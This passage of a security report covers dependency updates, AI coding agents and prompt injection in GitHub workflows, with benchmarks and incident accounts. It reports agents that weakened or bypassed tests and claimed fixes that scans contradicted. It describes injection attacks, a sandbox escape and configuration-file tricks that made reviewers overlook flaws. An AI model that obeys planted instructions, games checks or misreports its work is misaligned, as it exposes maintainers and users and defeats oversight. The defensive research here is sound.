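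No firewall could have stopped tj-actions or Gheist from exposing secrets, because both wrote them to GitHub's own logs, which a GitHub pipeline has to be able to write to. GitHub replaces known secret values in logs with asterisks, but code can get around this by changing the form of a secret before printing it. A job that holds no secrets can't leak them through its logs or any other output.

### Short-lived credentials with long-lived effects

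A credential that expires within an hour limits an attacker only if the attacker can't use it to make lasting changes. The November stealer used whatever cloud access it found to create permanent Amazon access keys. It also rewrote the rules of an Amazon role so that any Amazon customer could use the role, and changed Azure applications so that workflows in the compromised repository could still sign in. Zorz reports that the changes to the Amazon role and the Azure applications survive even if the victim replaces every secret, so the victim has to find and undo each change.

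The workflow's cloud role therefore needs narrow permissions as well as short-lived credentials. The job that deploys notes-api has to upload a new version and restart the service. It doesn't need to create access keys or change who may sign in. If its role allows neither, an attacker who steals the credential loses access when it expires.

### Losses outside the pipeline

Most of these precautions take little effort once somebody has set them up. InfoQ notes that only the moderate changes took effect automatically, while trusted and staged publishing are optional and unevenly adopted. A large company can assign a team to divide jobs, pin actions and narrow cloud roles, but the sole maintainer of a small package that the company may depend on has to do this work in their spare time.

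Containment also makes quick testing safer. A project can test a new release within minutes of publication, in a job with nothing to steal, and still wait three days before merging it. Maintainers learn early whether the update breaks anything, and if it turns out to be an urgent fix, the tests are already done.

Limiting what the pipeline can access helps much less once a malicious release has merged. A poisoned dependency that reaches the live service runs with access to whatever the service needs to work, such as the database password and the users' data, and dividing the pipeline's jobs cannot remove that access. The malicious versions of chalk and debug did their harm in the browsers of people who visited the finished websites, and a pipeline with no secrets would still have built and delivered those sites.

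## The case for giving dependency work to AI agents

Whether a project merges updates quickly, delays them or filters its alerts, somebody has to judge which alerts matter, repair any code an update breaks and review the result before it merges. Companies that sell AI agents for this work, such as GitHub and the security company Snyk, argue that there is far more of it than people get through.

The backlog is large. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) draws on 459 million findings from Snyk's scanner between April and September 2026, counting a flaw once for every project that contains it. A fixed version existed for 94% of the findings, but only about 10% had been resolved. New flaws also keep appearing. In early October the researchers, most of whom work at Snyk, picked a safe version for each of 307 upgrades, and within three days a new advisory had made two of their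 choices out of date.

Many of the unresolved findings are probably flaws in code that the project can't reach, so the backlog overstates the danger. But some updates stall because they might break the program, and faster merging can't fix that. About a quarter of the fixes in Snyk's data require a new major version, which may be incompatible with the existing code. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite an earlier study of 306 bot proposals that Java developers had discussed and then rejected. The developers were worried about incompatibility in about half of them.

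### One alert from start to finish

In October 2025, GitHub began letting developers assign alerts about flaws in their own code to its Copilot agent (GitHub, 2025). It extended this to dependency alerts in April 2026 (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, 2026). Anyone with write access to the repository can assign an alert.

Suppose notes-api uses glob, a package that finds files by name, to export a user's attachments. An advisory reports a flaw in glob 8.1.0 that the maintainers fixed only in version 10. The advisory is invented, but the code changes below come from a real glob update in the web-archiving tool js-wacz. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses that update as an example.

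Dependabot raises an alert and proposes the new version. The tests fail because notes-api calls `glob.sync`, and version 10 provides it as `globSync`. A developer opens the alert, selects "Assign to Agent" and picks Codex. The agent reads the advisory, searches notes-api for uses of glob, and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix. If tests fail, it tries to repair the cause. Here it has to change the lines that import and call the function. It also has to edit the test file, which uses `glob.sync` to count the files it expects to find. The developer then reads the changes, marks the draft as ready and merges it.

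A person made these edits in js-wacz. They are small, but someone had to find out what had changed in glob and which code the changes affected.

GitHub also suggests using agents when a package contains malware and no fixed version exists. The agent can downgrade the package to its last safe release, which Dependabot's security updates don't do. A developer can assign several agents to one alert and compare their draft fixes. GitHub warns that the fixes may be incomplete or cause new problems, and tells developers to always review them.

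### Agents already in pipelines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each provide an action that runs their agent inside a GitHub workflow. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that mention Google's Gemini CLI Action. These are counts of files, and one project may have several.

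The label "AI-assisted" doesn't reliably indicate what an action can do. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 candidate actions and classed only 160 as agents that could do things such as edit files or run commands. Another 572 used a language model without those abilities, and 301 didn't use one at all.

Agents still write a small share of pull requests, even in projects that use them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) covers 489 popular Python projects with at least one pull request from an agent. Agents wrote 9,428 of the 220,612 pull requests in those projects, or about 4%.

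### How often agents repair a breaking update

Agents have become better at repairing builds that dependency updates break. *Byam* (2025) reports that a language model with detailed prompts repaired 26 of 97 such Java builds, while an earlier agent repaired 19.

Luo and colleagues built a harder test from bot proposals that had needed a person's help. They kept 203 of 4,660 merged proposals, those in which they could show that the update made the tests fail and the person's repair made them pass. Each agent had an hour to do the update, and the researchers then ran tests that the agent had not seen. The best of ten combinations of tool and model, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 tasks. Telling it to read the migration guide and search for every use of the old code raised that to 115. All ten combinations failed the same 65 tasks.

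The agents most often failed by stopping before the repair was complete. In one task, a new version of a GitLab library changed the type of its ID numbers. Two agents updated the code that talked to GitLab, but both left in place a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old type. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, which deliberately excluded routine updates that bots can handle alone.

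VulnBump is closer to a normal workload, because it includes easy upgrades. Its 307 upgrades come from 43 real projects, and an attempt passes only if the dependencies install, the targeted flaws are gone, the project builds and every test that passed before still passes. Pasiunaite and colleagues compared a plain version change with three agents running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Method | Targeted flaws removed | Project still works | Both |
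|---|---|---|---|
| Version change only | 62.2% | 64.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Code alone | 63.5% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan | 83.7% | 92.8% | 77.5% |
| Snyk's own agent | 97.1% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

The agents kept the project working about equally often, and differed mainly in whether they removed the flaw. Claude Code alone failed 124 times, and the flaw was still there in 107 of those cases. In 70 of the 124 failures, the agent had reported fixing flaws that the scan still found. Passing tests can't show that a flaw remains, since an old dependency rarely breaks anything. A project that lets agents prepare security updates therefore needs to scan the result again before merging it.

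Snyk's agent won a test that Snyk designed and scored using its own database. Claude Code had no access to that database when it worked alone, so it may have lost some points because another database listed a different fixed version. Each method also had only one attempt at each upgrade. The scoring ignored any new flaws an upgrade brought in, and 62 of the Snyk agent's 307 attempts brought in known flaws, about twice as many as for either version of Claude Code. The gain from giving Claude Code the scan is more convincing than the product ranking, because a scanner supplies a fact that the model can't reliably remember or find on the web.

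Major upgrades remain difficult. Snyk's agent passed 96% of the smaller upgrades but 81% of the major ones, while Claude Code on its own passed 70% and 42%. All three agents failed on the same 23 upgrades, mostly moves to a new major version of a large Java framework.

### How often maintainers merge the result

Dependency work, documentation and testing were the agents' three most frequent tasks in the Python projects. Maintainers merged at least 80% of the agents' dependency proposals in most periods, compared with about 85% of people's proposals of all kinds.

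The merge rate is lower for security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined agents' pull requests from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and found 113 dependency updates made for security reasons. Maintainers merged 65.7% of those they had decided on, compared with 53.9% of agents' fixes for specific flaws in the code.

Dependabot's proposals are merged about as often as those from agents. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the developers of Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, merged 68.6% of Dependabot's 790 proposals, slightly less than in He and colleagues' older data. Agents may be getting the harder updates, in which case an equal merge rate would be to their credit, but none of these studies compares agents and Dependabot on similar updates.

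### Old and vulnerable versions

Agents also choose dependencies while doing other work, such as adding PDF export to notes-api. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new dependency, and that three quarters of those specified a version.

Agents do not always choose a good version. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) checked the versions that agents and people had added or moved to. Of the agents' choices, 2.46% already had a known flaw, compared with 1.64% of the people's. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' flawed choices. Moving to it would have required a major upgrade in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people.

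Overall, the agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. This comparison makes the agents look worse than the evidence supports, because the researchers didn't match the tasks. People who set out to fix flaws will remove more of them than an agent that is adding a feature.

The bad choices probably arise because a model learns the versions that were current when its training data was collected. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither agent chose an outdated npm or PyPI package, mostly because they used commands that look up the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents declared an outdated version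 there every time. They typically specified v4 of `actions/checkout` when v7.0.1 was current, and they used a movable tag, the kind the tj-actions attacker exploited.

Sharma and colleagues address outdated dependencies with a program that checks each one against the registry before the agent can save the file. If the version is old, the program blocks the change and gives the newest release. This corrected 93% of the outdated runs with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek rejected the correction a few times, treating a version newer than its training data as a prompt injection.

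The check has a serious drawback, though, because it requires the newest release no matter how recently it was published. During the three hours when axios 1.14.1 was available, agents would have had to install it. A better rule would accept any version that has no advisory against it and has passed the project's cooldown.

### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, a method called slopsquatting.

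Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. An attacker who published one package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

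Few attackers seem to have registered the names that the models invented. About 1% were registered within six months, and some of those registrations may have been harmless. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed, and someone published malware under another after Churilov's experiment.

Churilov tested plain answers rather than agents, which get an error when they try to install a missing package and can then look for a real one. If an attacker has registered the name, however, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. Sharma and colleagues' program has the same limit because it only checks that a package exists. A cooldown in the package manager would help if the attacker had registered the name recently.

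### Weakened tests

An agent that can edit tests can make a failing update pass without repairing anything. Luo and colleagues found that agents had weakened or bypassed tests in 71 of their 1,262 failed runs. Hidden tests exposed the failures in the experiment, but an ordinary project has none, so an auto-merge rule would merge the update because every check had passed.

Forbidding agents to edit tests would block many legitimate repairs. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the people who originally did the update changed existing tests or their supporting files to match the new version, as in the glob example. A project could instead let agents edit tests but require a person to approve those edits.

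Agents can also fail without changing the tests. Pasiunaite and colleagues report that 61.8% of failed attempts in Luo's benchmark passed the build or the tests visible to the agent. In VulnBump, 91 of the 307 upgrades came from projects with four or fewer passing tests, and so few tests would miss most mistakes.

### More proposals than people can read

Agents reduce the work of writing proposals, but a person still has to read them. The average project in VulnBump needed seven upgrades. A developer who assigned each one to three agents, as GitHub's feature allows, would have 21 drafts to compare. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research that found that most rejected agent proposals had failed their build or tests, duplicated other work or been abandoned by their reviewers.

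Review also takes time without always changing the outcome. In the Galaxy project, developers merged about 87% of proposals whether or not anyone had requested a reviewer, but the median time to merge was 0.64 days with a requested reviewer and 0.28 days without. Some of the difference may come from people requesting reviewers for harder changes.

Advocates could reply that agents can also do much of the reviewing, and cite Claude's results in VEX-Bench. But an agent that reviews strangers' code is exposed to prompt injection.

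Developers with limited time for review would do best to spend it on major upgrades, where there is more new code to check and the agents fail most often. Snyk's agent changed the program's own code in 52% of its successful major upgrades, but in only 5% of its successful smaller ones.

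## Can an agent in the pipeline be kept from obeying strangers?

Many of the jobs maintainers most want to give an agent, such as sorting new issues and reviewing proposed changes, involve reading text written by strangers. The agent's language model receives this text and the maintainers' instructions as one sequence, and has to infer from context which instructions to follow.

Isbarov and colleagues use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make it dangerous for an agent to obey strangers: the agent reads untrusted text, can reach private data and can send data out. An agent in a pipeline often meets all three, because it reads issues, runs on a machine that holds credentials and can post public comments.

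### Prompts, outputs and configuration files

Suppose notes-api has an agent that labels new issues and reviews proposed changes. The workflow copies each issue's title and body into the prompt, below the maintainers' request to choose labels. If the body contains an instruction, the agent may follow it and run a command or edit a file. Wang and colleagues call this path "prompt-to-agent".

An attack can also work on a model that has no tools and only returns text, if a later script uses that text without checking it, for example by pasting it into a shell command. A stranger who can influence the model's answer can then influence what the script does. Wang and colleagues call this path "prompt-to-script".

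In configuration-file injection, someone proposes a change to notes-api that adds or edits a file such as CLAUDE.md. The review workflow checks out the proposed version of the project, and the agent's software loads the file as the owner's standing instructions before the review begins. The file therefore governs how the agent reviews the change that contains it, even though nobody has merged it.

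### How many workflows are open to strangers

Wang and colleagues built a program that analyzes workflow files to trace strangers' text, such as an issue's title, through prompts, model outputs and scripts. It drops a path if a check prevents outsiders from starting the workflow. The program flagged 519 of the 13,392 workflows in their collection. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, in 440 repositories.

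That is slightly under 4% of the workflows. The researchers based this judgement on the workflow files and a stated set of assumptions, so some of the attacks might fail in practice. The program also missed some real flaws. The researchers found 13 when they checked 400 reports that only other scanners had raised.

| | Confirmed cases | Share of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the stranger's text comes from** | | |
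| Issue title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| Title or body of a proposed change | 50 | 10.1% |
| Comment or review | 24 | 4.8% |
| Branch name or commit message | 18 | 3.6% |
| **Path** | | |
| Prompt-to-agent | 103 | 20.8% |
| Prompt-to-script | 419 | 84.5% |

Some cases have more than one source, and 26 have both paths. The study did not count configuration files from unmerged changes.

Most of the confirmed cases don't involve an agent. GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, accounts for 393 of the 496, although only 795 workflows in the collection used it. Anthropic's Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 workflows but accounts for only 13 cases. The most likely reason is that Claude Code Action, by default, doesn't run for people without write access to the repository, while ai-inference has no such check.

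Few maintainers add a check of their own. The program found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach something sensitive, and 362 of them had an effective check. The action provided a check in 335 of those, and the workflow's authors had written one in 56, including some that had both. Safe defaults in a few popular actions therefore protect far more projects than advice to maintainers does.

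The 496 cases vary widely in severity. In 391, the stranger could cause a change on GitHub, though this might be only a wrong label or an unwanted comment. In 307, the stranger could reach a shell command or another tool.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used another agent, Claude, to sort their issues. From 21 December 2025, whenever anyone opened an issue, a workflow started Claude with the issue's title in its prompt and permission to run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

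Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days and describes it in *Clinejection*. When Khan tested it on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in a doctored issue title every time. The title made installing a package look like a routine preliminary step. Claude installed the package, whose install script then ran code that Claude had not read.

The workflow's token could do little beyond reading code and editing issues. But the workflow shared a cache with Cline's nightly release workflow, so an attacker could poison the cache and wait for the release workflow to load it. The release workflow held the keys for publishing nightly builds, and those keys could also publish ordinary releases.

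Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Someone deleted the wrong npm token, and the npm page used to check the work showed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

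On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. The release was available for about eight hours, so a one-day cooldown would have avoided it.

Neither account proves how the token was stolen. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed in a way that matched a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published earlier. Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but isn't certain the attacker used it.

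Cline now publishes without a stored npm key and no longer uses caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It has promised that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. GitHub's June 2026 limit on cache access is meant to stop an attack from spreading from the issue workflow to the release workflow.

### From an issue to the Codex package

On 11 November 2026, the security company Depi disclosed a longer exploit chain of the same kind. The chain, described in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026), starts with the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository, which is also Wang and colleagues' main example. Depi's scanner had flagged the labeller, and some Depi customers had assumed the warning was a false positive.

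The researchers planted instructions in an issue, which let them run code inside the sandbox that confines the agent's commands. They escaped the sandbox through debugging channels exposed in the runner's temporary folder and read secrets from a program's memory. After poisoning the cache, they gained control over what OpenAI would publish to npm as its official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

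The labeller already partly separated reading from writing, since a separate job applied the labels. Someone reading the workflow file might have concluded that a stranger could do little more than mislabel issues. Wang and colleagues' study shows where strangers can get in, but it may understate what they can do once inside because it leaves out sandbox escapes and cache poisoning.

### Gaps in the vendors' protections

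AI companies have added protections to their agents, and researchers spent much of 2026 getting around them. In April, Aonan Guan disclosed a set of attacks called Comment and Control. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Google's agent posted its own API key publicly on an issue. Guan also bypassed three further protections that GitHub had given its Copilot agent, which removed credentials from the agent's environment, scanned its output for secrets and limited its network connections.

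A check on who starts the agent can also fail. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that Claude Code Action's check let through any account whose name marked it as a bot. Anyone can register a GitHub app, and the app can open issues in public repositories that haven't installed it. Anthropic's own repository for the action had a workflow with this weakness, so an attacker could have changed code that thousands of other projects run. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

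RyotaK then found a way to put an attacker's words into a maintainer's issue. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied it. An attacker could use such a workflow to steal a token with permission to edit issues, then wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking Claude for help. If the attacker rewrote the issue before Claude fetched it, Claude would treat the new text as the maintainer's request. Claude Code Action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow has started.

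Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's shell ran in a sandbox without credentials, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could read the project's Anthropic API key. Microsoft's test issue also got Claude to alter the key slightly before printing it, so that GitHub's secret scanner didn't recognise it. Anthropic blocked access to the files concerned within a week of the report.

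Microsoft had begun looking because its analysts were seeing injection attempts in public repositories. Some attackers hid instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but the model still reads. In a copy of a large documentation project, somebody disguised an attack as a feature request, and the agent proposed a change that would have stolen site visitors' login sessions. Microsoft thinks the attacker was rehearsing. The agent couldn't merge its own proposal, but an auto-merge rule that trusted the project's agent could have merged it.

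In August, the security company Novee presented flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026), a single issue from a stranger could trigger these flaws in the companies' own repositories, which used the default settings.

RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to get around Claude Code's permission system and run commands. After that experience, RyotaK advises projects not to let people without write access start the agent, even with narrow permissions.

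### Descriptions compared with configuration files

These cases show that attacks can work, but not which models or paths are most vulnerable. GitInject, the test framework built by Isbarov and colleagues, compares them more systematically. It creates a temporary GitHub repository with a real workflow, opens a malicious issue or proposal and waits for the agent to finish. Where possible, it then uses GitHub's API to check whether the attack succeeded.

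The researchers ran eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every agent, but of the 23 combinations that did apply, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack the researchers rated severe.

The table shows how many attacks worked against each model through ordinary text, meaning the body of an issue or the description of a proposed change, and through a configuration file. It leaves out the tests of Cline's agent and one attack that only runs up the project's bill:

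| Model | Through ordinary text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

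Six of the nine models resisted all the ordinary-text attacks counted in the table, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in configuration files. The attacks were much the same in both places. One told Google's agent to recover an API key. It failed against all three Gemini models when placed in the description of a change, but worked against all three when placed in the configuration file GEMINI.md.

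Injected instructions work better in configuration files because the agent's software tells the model to follow those files. Claude Code Action tells the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md, so a model that obeys a stranger's version is following its instructions. Developers can't simply remove this rule, because maintainers use the file to tell the agent about their project's conventions.

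The companies have since released successors to the best models in the table, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would be risky to assume that the successors are safe, because Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed both files despite being the most capable Gemini model in the test. The evidence that the other two resist is also weak, because it comes from only two attacks, run five times each. An attack that fails five times out of five could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

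The low numbers for ordinary text show only that particular texts failed, and several of those asked fairly directly for credentials. Khan's issue title, which asked for something that looked harmless, worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5. Isbarov and colleagues tried ten rewordings of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, as before, all of them failed in the description and worked in the configuration file. But rewording an attack is a weaker test than facing an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

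The attack that the table leaves out runs up the project's bill by giving the agent an extremely long description to process. It also arrives as ordinary text, and it worked against every provider's agent, including one running Claude Opus 4.7. Each proposal cost the project up to $1.11 in model charges and cost the attacker nothing. Training a model to resist suspicious instructions doesn't help much, because the agent doesn't have to do anything it would normally refuse.

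Somewhat newer models have also obeyed instructions hidden in code. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack works on a standard installation when the user runs the agent in its automated review mode and asks it to scan a library for vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Using an agent to vet new releases of dependencies exposes the agent to this kind of attack.

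The configuration-file problem extends beyond GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tried two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, where both worked in all five runs when delivered through CLAUDE.md. Both failed on GitLab when delivered through the description. On Hugging Face, the description worked in all five runs for one attack and in one run for the other.

A GitHub project's exposure depends partly on which event triggers the agent. An agent usually needs an API key to run, but GitHub withholds secrets from fork proposals under the ordinary `pull_request` event. A project that wants strangers' proposals reviewed automatically may therefore use the riskier `pull_request_target`. The researchers switched Google's agent to `pull_request_target` but left the Claude and Codex workflows on `pull_request`. Their results for Claude and Codex probably apply best to projects that have found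 some way to give the agent its key.

### A reviewer told what to ignore

One of the configuration-file attacks aims to get vulnerable code past the reviewer rather than to steal anything. The attacker proposes a new security module for a web application, with a subtle flaw in how it compares secret tokens that an outsider could exploit by measuring how long the comparison takes. The same proposal adds a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to leave such comparisons alone because a separate security team reviews them.

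Claude reported that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. Without the file, Claude found the flaw in the same code. The attack worked on all seven models that were vulnerable to configuration files, and a false notice in the proposal's description also worked on three of them.

A manipulated review is harder to notice than a leaked credential because it looks like an ordinary favourable review, whereas the leak leaves a strange comment or an unexpected command in the log. To catch the manipulation, a maintainer would have to read the code or wonder why a proposal for a security module also changes the reviewer's instructions. If notes-api let the agent's approval count towards auto-merge, the attacker could in effect approve their own change.

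### Why simulated tests missed the attacks

Researchers often test agents in simulated environments, where a program intercepts each command and returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues ran the same attacks on GitHub and in three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Of the 69 combinations of attack, model and task they compared, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted four of those 14, and the other two simulators predicted none.

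The simulators had no realistic runner. On GitHub, the standard checkout action normally saves the workflow token in the local repository's Git settings, so an agent that followed a stranger's instruction to read those settings would find a live token. In the simulators, the agent found no token, so they recorded the attack as a failure even though the agent had obeyed.

AgentDojo also raised eight false alarms because it lacked the sandbox and network limits that stop some attacks in practice. GitHub's own rules can stop an attack too. In another test, a malicious error message led Claude to move a release tag to unreviewed code in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. When the attempt came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because it needed a piece of information that GitHub doesn't provide for forks.

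InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Because most attacks did fail in the live tests, these predictions were correct in 80% of cases, more often than AgentDojo's. A vendor's claim that its agent passed a simulated test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will resist attacks in a particular workflow.

### What the defences stop and cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through proposed changes. They also gave the agent five legitimate review tasks, such as spotting vulnerable code or out-of-date documentation, to see how much usefulness each defence cost:

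| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the workflow token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

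The first defence is one line in the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout action from saving the token. It had no drawbacks in the test. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key the agent uses to access its model.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that needed a shell, but it didn't stop attackers from manipulating the agent's reviews, because the agent can overlook a flaw without using any tools.

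Removing Markdown files keeps the agent from reading CLAUDE.md and its equivalents, but it also hides the project's documentation and the owner's genuine instructions. It may not work for long, because each vendor decides which files its agent follows, and a project's list of files to remove can be out of date after the next release. Google's agent can load commands from another type of file, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test whether attackers could exploit either feature. It would be safer to take every agent setting from the main branch and none from the proposed change.

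With these three defences together, two attacks still worked: the false notice in a proposal's description and the one that ran up the bill. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks in this test, but only because they all came from outsiders. This restriction also means strangers get no automatic review, although maintainers often most want help with strangers' proposals. RyotaK's bot account and edited issue show how an attacker might get past such a filter.

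Restricting the agent to advice stops it from merging code by itself, but all nine attacks still worked. The agent can leak a credential, and a maintainer who trusts its misleading review may merge the change anyway.

Many projects also tell the agent in its prompt to ignore instructions from strangers. Microsoft recommends this as an extra layer that stops simple attacks. Wang and colleagues don't count it as a defense in their analysis, because the same model processes both the warning and the attack and has to choose which to follow.

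### Approval before the agent runs

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a workflow run from an outside contributor before any job starts. Until then the agent doesn't run, so it can't leak a key, write a misleading review or run up a bill. Once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed to the contributor's instructions as it would be without the approval step.

The maintainer therefore has to look for instructions to the agent as well as bad code. A new AGENTS.md is easy to see in the list of changed files, but an HTML comment in the description is invisible unless the maintainer opens the original text. These checks are reasonable for notes-api if it gets a few outside proposals a week, but a project that receives hundreds would spend much of the time the agent was supposed to save on them.

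### Separating reading from writing

Microsoft recommends a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent's workflow should never combine all three of these abilities:

- It processes text from untrusted people.
- It can reach secrets or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

To label issues in notes-api, a model would read each issue in a job that has no shell, no repository secrets and no write permission, and return a list of labels. A second job, which runs no model, would apply only the labels that appear on a fixed list. A stranger could still get the wrong label onto an issue, but that does little harm as long as no label starts another workflow.

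The Codex labeller shows that two jobs aren't enough if the first can affect later ones in other ways. The job that reads strangers' text also needs a read-only cache and a runner with nothing worth stealing in its memory except the key it needs for the model. Microsoft advises giving each workflow its own key and watching for unusual use. A spending limit on each key would also cap the bill an attacker could run up.

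Wang and colleagues suggest another kind of separation, in which the workflow puts only the issue's number in the prompt and the agent fetches the text with a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the agent still reads them when it fetches the issue. RyotaK's attack worked on a workflow that did this, so limiting what the agent can do is still necessary.

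Agents that repair code are harder to confine because they have to write changes. A project could run the agent on a runner with no credentials, have it save its changes to a file, and let a separate job open them as a draft proposal. If a stranger's text has influenced the changes, the project should treat them like a stranger's proposal and test them without access to secrets.

Dependency updates can bring in strangers' text even when no stranger has opened an issue or pull request. Dependabot copies a package's release notes, which whoever controls the package can write, into its pull requests. If an attacker took over Fastify, a malicious release could reach notes-api with release notes addressed to the reviewing agent. An author filter that trusts Dependabot would let them through. The agent can still flag suspicious code for a person to read, but its approval shouldn't count towards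 merging the release, because the publisher may have written part of the agent's prompt.

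## Which is riskier in the first days, the old version or the new one?

An agent's approval can't establish that a new release is safe, so a team still has to decide how long to wait before installing one. Suppose Fastify 5.6.1 came out this morning and fixes a flaw in 5.6.0. If the notes-api team installs it today, the release may contain malicious code, but if they wait, an attacker may exploit the flaw first. The team can compare these risks by calculating the expected loss from each, which is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do.

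### The expected loss from waiting

For a project that installs a new release when it is *d* days old:

expected loss = P × U(d) × M + F(d) × K

- P is the chance that the release was poisoned when it came out.
- U(d) is the share of poisoned releases that nobody has caught by age *d*. It falls as the project waits.
- M is the damage from installing a poisoned release.
- F(d) is the chance that someone uses the open flaw against this particular project within *d* days. It rises as the project waits.
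- K is the damage from that attack.

U(d) has the best evidence behind it. Of the ten attacks on Dreizler's list, five would have outlasted a one-day wait, three a three-day wait and two a wait of one or two weeks. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, a blog post that builds a similar model, uses a guessed curve that gives 48% after one day, 30% after three and 21% after seven. The close match is only mildly reassuring, because the guess was probably informed by many of the same incidents.

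P is much less certain. The same post gives a guess of about one malicious release every ten years among the packages a careful team might adopt. If notes-api takes in 200 updates a year, that is one malicious release in 2,000 updates.

### Three updates to notes-api

The first example is a routine update to a package that formats dates, with no known flaw in the old version. The second is the Fastify fix, for a flaw that attackers are already using and that anyone on the internet can reach. The third fixes a flaw in a build tool, which an attacker could trigger only by proposing a specially written change to the project. All the figures in this table are assumptions:

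| Assumption | Routine update | Fastify fix | Build-tool fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the release is poisoned | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Damage from a poisoned release | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
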